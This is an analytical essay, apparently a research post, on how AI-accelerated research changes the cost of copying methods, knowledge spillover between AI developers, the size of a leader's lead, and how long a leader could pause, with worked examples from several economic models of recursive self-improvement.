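AI also makes other people's research easier to copy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce published research. The model must rerun a paper's analysis from its code and data and check that the results match. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were scoring near the maximum.

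Rerunning someone's code is the easiest kind of copying. Rebuilding a method from a paper alone is harder, and working one out from a rival's hints, as DeepSeek may have done after o1, is harder still. CORE-Bench provides little evidence about the two harder kinds, but it suggests that a short public method with code, like Moonshot AI's version of Muon, now takes very little human work to reproduce and test.

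AI may help copiers more than inventors. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its speed-up from AI was concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment. Copying requires less judgment than inventing, because the copier already knows that the method works and roughly what it should achieve.

Suppose a new method takes 10 person-years of judgment and 10 of engineering. An imitator needs the same engineering but only 3 person-years of judgment, so the copy costs 65% as much as the original, in line with Mansfield's average. Now suppose AI makes the engineering five times as fast.

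| | Inventor | Copier | Copier's cost as a share of the inventor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 person-years | 13 person-years | 65% |
| AI speeds up engineering fivefold | 12 person-years | 5 person-years | 42% |
| AI speeds up everything fivefold | 4 person-years | 2.6 person-years | 65% |

The copier's extra advantage lasts only while AI is much better at engineering than at choosing what to try. Once AI is equally good at both, copying again costs 65% as much as inventing, though both cost far less than before.

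Cheaper labour also shortens only part of the imitation lag. Suppose a rival takes a month to hear of a method and decide to use it, three months to work it out and rebuild its software, and three months to train a new model. If AI makes the middle step 2.5 times as fast, the total falls from 7 months to 5.2. For the earlier example, which saves $2 billion a year, that would cut the method's value to the inventor from about $1.13 billion to $0.85 billion. Even if the middle step took no time, a lag of four months would remain, unless training runs also got shorter or the rival had already started one that could use the method.

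AI can reproduce a published paper in an afternoon, but it can't help a competitor copy a data recipe that nobody outside Anthropic has heard of. As copying from public sources gets easier, secrecy becomes more valuable to the inventor, which may be one reason Anthropic redacted so much.

### Rivals with AI researchers of their own

Other developers are also automating their research, so they don't need to copy Anthropic's system to get a similar gain. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. Field and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, on the plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't measure how much AI has already sped up work at OpenAI or Google.

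Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the index score of Claude Opus 4.7 nearly two months before Anthropic released that model in April 2026. Google's engineers, at least, could therefore have had an assistant about as good as the one Anthropic's paying customers had, though probably not as good as the Mythos model that Anthropic's staff were using by then.

Chinese developers get comparable models later. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short cyber tasks. Kwa associates Opus 4.5 and 4.6 with Anthropic's 2.5-fold rise in code output in late 2025. If GLM-5.2 is about as useful for research, Z.ai's staff could have had that help some six to eight months after Anthropic's did. By then Anthropic was merging eight times as much code as it used to. Z.ai also has fewer chips to run its agents on, and a model that matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks may be much less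 useful for a week-long experiment.

GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so any developer can run it on its own machines and use it to work on training code. The seller can't see the developer's requests, cut off its account or forbid competing products. Laboratories that can't build a strong model themselves will probably get automated research mainly through open models, and its quality will depend on how far those models trail closed ones.

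Anthropic's public results don't yet show that it kept the speed-up to itself. In the models it released between November 2025 and April 2026, after its progress had begun to accelerate, it was at most 3.6 months behind another closed developer and only once ahead of all of them. thezvi notes that one could argue from public models alone that progress hadn't changed, apart from one step up at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic may have been building a lead that customers couldn't see, or OpenAI and Google may also have sped up and withheld their best models.

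## What faster research does to a lead when knowledge spreads

Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and part of what it learns will reach its rivals. The size of its lead will depend on both its speed and how much its rivals learn from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple model of this for two countries, which works just as well for two companies.

The follower gains a units of capability a month from its own research. It also learns from the leader, and each month this closes a fixed share d of the gap between them. If the leader gains v units a month and the gap is G, the monthly change in the gap is

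v − a − d × G

While the gap is small, the follower has little to learn from the leader and falls further behind. As the gap grows, the follower learns more each month, until it moves as fast as the leader. The gap then settles at

G = (v − a)/d

Gan gets the lag in months by dividing the gap by the speed of a follower that keeps pace with the leader. At the settled gap that speed is v, so the calendar lag is

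lag = (v − a)/(d × v)

The follower's own research can't be negative, so the lag never settles above 1/d. A follower that learns a tenth of the gap every month (d = 0.1) ends up at most ten months behind, however fast the leader moves.

One unit is what the leader gains in a month at its original speed, or about 1.2 ECI points at 14 points a year. Suppose v is 1, a is 0.2 and d is 0.1.

| What changes | Settled gap | Settled lag |
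|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 units | 8 months |
| Both double their research speed | 16 units | 8 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 18 units | 9 months |
| Both double their speed and secrecy halves d | 32 units | 16 months |
| Both double their speed and d doubles too | 8 units | 4 months |

Faster research widens the capability gap between leader and follower much more than it lengthens the follower's lag in months. Even when only the leader speeds up, the gap more than doubles while the lag grows by one month. Secrecy increases both the gap and the lag.

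The last row matters because AI also makes copying faster. If knowledge spreads twice as fast and everyone does research twice as fast, the same race plays out in half the time. The follower will probably do worse than that because it still has to wait for its next training run, so d is likely to rise by less than research speed does.

The gap and the lag take time to settle at these values. With d at 0.1, the gap moves halfway to its new level in about seven months. When both developers double their speed, the lag falls at first, because the follower is passing levels that the leader reached at its old, slower speed. In the example, the lag drops from 8 months to about 5.8 after half a year, while the gap widens from 8 units to 11.5. The lag then climbs back towards 8 months. Someone who tracked only the lag could easily conclude that the follower had become better at copying. Some of the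 recent shortening of open models' lags may have this cause.

### How long a leader could stop

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development of the most capable models to give safety work time to catch up. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the policy institute GovAI, quotes Amodei's argument that America can slow down only as much as its lead allows before Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

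One might guess that a leader six months ahead can stop for six months. In Gan's model it can stop for longer, because a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. Starting from a gap of G, catching up with a leader that has stopped takes

ln(1 + d × G/a)/d

months. In the example above, the follower starts 8 units behind and at first keeps gaining a full unit a month. After eight months it is still about 2.5 units behind and depends mostly on its own slow research. It draws level after about 16 months. A follower with no research of its own would get ever closer and never arrive.

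At the settled gap, the formula simplifies to ln(v/a)/d. If both developers double their research speed, v/a doesn't change, so the room to stop stays at 16 months. If only the leader doubles its speed, the room to stop eventually grows to 23 months.

Gan's main case assumes that a six-month lead takes twelve months to close. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. Gan then calculated that, to match these numbers, the follower has to learn 10.6% of the gap each month and get 81% of its initial progress from the leader. The 81% therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates.

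The answer depends quite a lot on how much of its own research the follower does. Gan also varies that amount while keeping the lead at six months.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |

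Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower in the top row does research as if it had less than 2% of the leader's compute. China has about 6% of America's compute, which would put it near the second row. A six-month lead would then amount to about nine months. This estimate is still rough because national totals are a poor guide to any one company's compute, but it seems a better guess for China than twelve months.

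The extra room also depends on the assumption that the follower learns a fixed share of the gap each month. If a rival instead copied every advance exactly six months after the leader made it, the rival would catch up six months after the leader stopped. Distillation may work more like this, because a follower can train on the leader's latest model within a few months, whether the gap is large or small. Gan's model also assumes that knowledge flows only from leader to follower, but American developers can, and probably do, use methods that Chinese developers publish.

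A leader can slow down instead of stopping, and the follower will never overtake it as long as the leader still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. At half speed in the simple example, the gap settles at 3 units and the lag at six months. If the leader later stops completely, the follower catches up in about 9 months instead of 16.

In Gan's full model, which adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research, a leader can stay ahead by using only about 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, and a quarter of its compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. *America First*, a newsletter post, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given that the case for a global agreement assumes China would otherwise overtake it. In Gan's scenario it could slow down a great deal,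 but a leader that does the bare minimum of capability research would have so small a lead that it would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

If both countries stop research under an agreement, the gap stays fixed, but the time to react shrinks because new chips keep arriving. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months after two.

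Gan also compares ways to increase the room. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, a stand-in for chip controls, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads raises it to 14.9. Both calculations start from the same six-month gap, so they show only the immediate effect. If secrecy lasted long enough for the gap to settle at its new level, the room in the simple example would double from 16 months to 32.

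### Progress that rivals can't see yet

A developer can also build a lead before anyone else knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g within that range. Whenever the better model is ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Both companies may therefore prefer to move at speed g, which keeps the risk at zero.

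Each company sees the other's models only when they come out, L months after they exist. If one company secretly goes to full speed, its rival doesn't find out for L months. By then the company that cheated is ahead by

L × (1 − g)

With a four-month delay and g at one half, the lead is two months of full-speed progress. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because nothing leaks in this model. If leaks let the rival close a tenth of the remaining gap each month, half of the lead would be gone in about seven months. Leakage would therefore make cheating less tempting than Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

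Whether restraint can hold depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the risk of racing to one constant rate. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), restraint can't hold at any delay. If it is at least (1 − g)α, restraint can hold at every delay, because racing is too dangerous even with a head start. Between these limits, restraint can hold only when the delay is short enough. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Racing by both companies remains stable at every delay, so a short delay makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

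Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. An evaluator would only have to report what a model can do, not how the developer built it. Rivals would still learn something useful, as they did from OpenAI's o1 announcement.

### When developers speed each other up

So far, leakage has only helped the follower, but it could also speed up the whole field. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts with a single developer whose AI helps build its next AI. An improvement in AI makes later research more productive, to the extent that the gain survives testing, training and release. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Burtsev divides the gain in productivity by this increase in difficulty. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the result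 is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

For several developers, Burtsev puts these numbers in a table, with each developer's feedback on itself along the diagonal and its effects on the others in the remaining cells. The table's largest eigenvalue then replaces the single number. In a hypothetical pair, each developer's feedback on itself is 0.8 and its effect on the other is 0.3. An improvement worth 100 at one developer leads to improvements worth 80 there and 30 at its rival in the next cycle, or 110 in total, and 121 in the cycle after that. Progress across the pair therefore accelerates, although each developer's gains would fade if it were alone.

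| Effect on each other | Number for the pair | What an improvement of 100 leads to in the tenth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 259 |

Knowledge has to spill over in both directions for this to happen. If one developer's work has a spillover of 0.3 to its rival and there is none in return, the number for the pair stays at 0.8. With a return spillover of 0.1, it rises to about 0.97. A follower that distills a leader's model therefore pushes the pair towards acceleration only if knowledge also flows back, for example through published methods the leader can use.

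It may be hard to notice when feedback rises above 1, the point at which each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Burtsev shows that the length of the cycle limits how fast gains can grow, however much research a developer does. With feedback of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, the limit is about 21% a year. Fast progress isn't a reliable sign that feedback has passed 1, because more compute or staff speeds up research without changing feedback. Feedback below 1 is still useful, since at 0.8 an improvement of 100 leads to another 400 over all later cycles.

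Burtsev simulates three kinds of industry and measures capability from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (the limit of the present research approach), placing human-level general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Scenario | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to 0.5 | Further years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories with weak exchange | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange between developers | 0.8 | 6 months | 9.8 | 2.8 |
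| Competing blocs with uneven exchange | 1.2 | 12 months | 9.0 | 4.5 |

Developers that exchange freely get from 0.5 to 0.8 in less than half the time that closed laboratories need, with a fifth less research effort. The settings are illustrative, and Burtsev chose a strong exchange for the open case, so the size of the difference means little. The direction matters more, since it suggests that secrecy slows the leader too. If a leader's secrecy leads others to stop publishing, d falls in Gan's formula, but v may fall as well.

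### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors estimate how strong the feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1. The ECI rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. There is almost no direct evidence on how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort. For the product of these three numbers to reach 1, each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

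Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The economists conclude that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. They also think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high and that the return per point is rising.

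This estimate is already somewhat old, since its latest data are from July, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The twelvefold speed-up in October's staff polls would be 17% a point if spread over the same 16 points, which is above the threshold. But the models had improved in the meantime, and if they had gained another 7 points, the figure would be 11%. The polls are weak evidence in any case.

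The threshold is just as uncertain. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a return of 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So the difference between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

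The calculation also implicitly assumes a good deal of leakage, because the tripling in efficiency comes from models by many developers who had learned from each other. A laboratory cut off from everyone else would presumably get a lower return from its research and need more than 15% per point.

### What researchers would have to measure

A steady lag doesn't determine how long a leader could stop before a follower caught up, because followers with the same lag can differ in how much of their progress comes from their own research. Suppose a follower stays 6.5 months behind. If a fifth of its progress comes from its own research, it must learn about 12% of the gap each month, and it would need 13 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If four-fifths comes from its own research, it learns only about 3% of the gap each month but would catch up in a little over seven months.

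The best way to tell these followers apart is to see how they progress when the leader's knowledge stops reaching them. Defences against distillation offer a partial test, but the United States tightened access to rented chips at about the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. A cleaner test would be to train small models with and without a leader's outputs, though the results might not hold for the largest models. Data on when each developer first used a particular method would also help, since they would measure the spread of methods directly.

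Researchers could also follow the capability gap and the lag together for a year or more. If the gap grows and the lag ends up where it began, knowledge is probably spreading as fast as before. If both grow, the cause could be better secrecy or the follower having too few chips. In Gan's model, a shortage of chips alone can't raise the lag above 1/d, so a lag well above that would point to secrecy, though this test requires an independent estimate of d.

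Nobody has measured the effects that developers have on each other in Burtsev's table. Measuring them would require knowing how much a published method speeds up a rival's later research, and how much of that gain returns to the developer that published it. The Muon optimizer would be a natural place to start, because the dates are public and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have each used work the other published. The two companies would still have to disclose how much compute they saved and what they did with it.

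Cunningham and his co-authors list what AI companies could publish to test their condition. The most useful figures would be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public data exists on how much of the research budget goes to running AI. Companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff time and compute and see how much more the better-resourced teams achieve. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

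To test Fudenberg and Koh's model, outsiders would need to know when developers finish their AI models, which companies rarely disclose. Evaluators with access to several laboratories could record these dates and when each laboratory first used a given method, then publish the intervals without describing the methods. Competing developers would have to give the same evaluator access to their laboratories.
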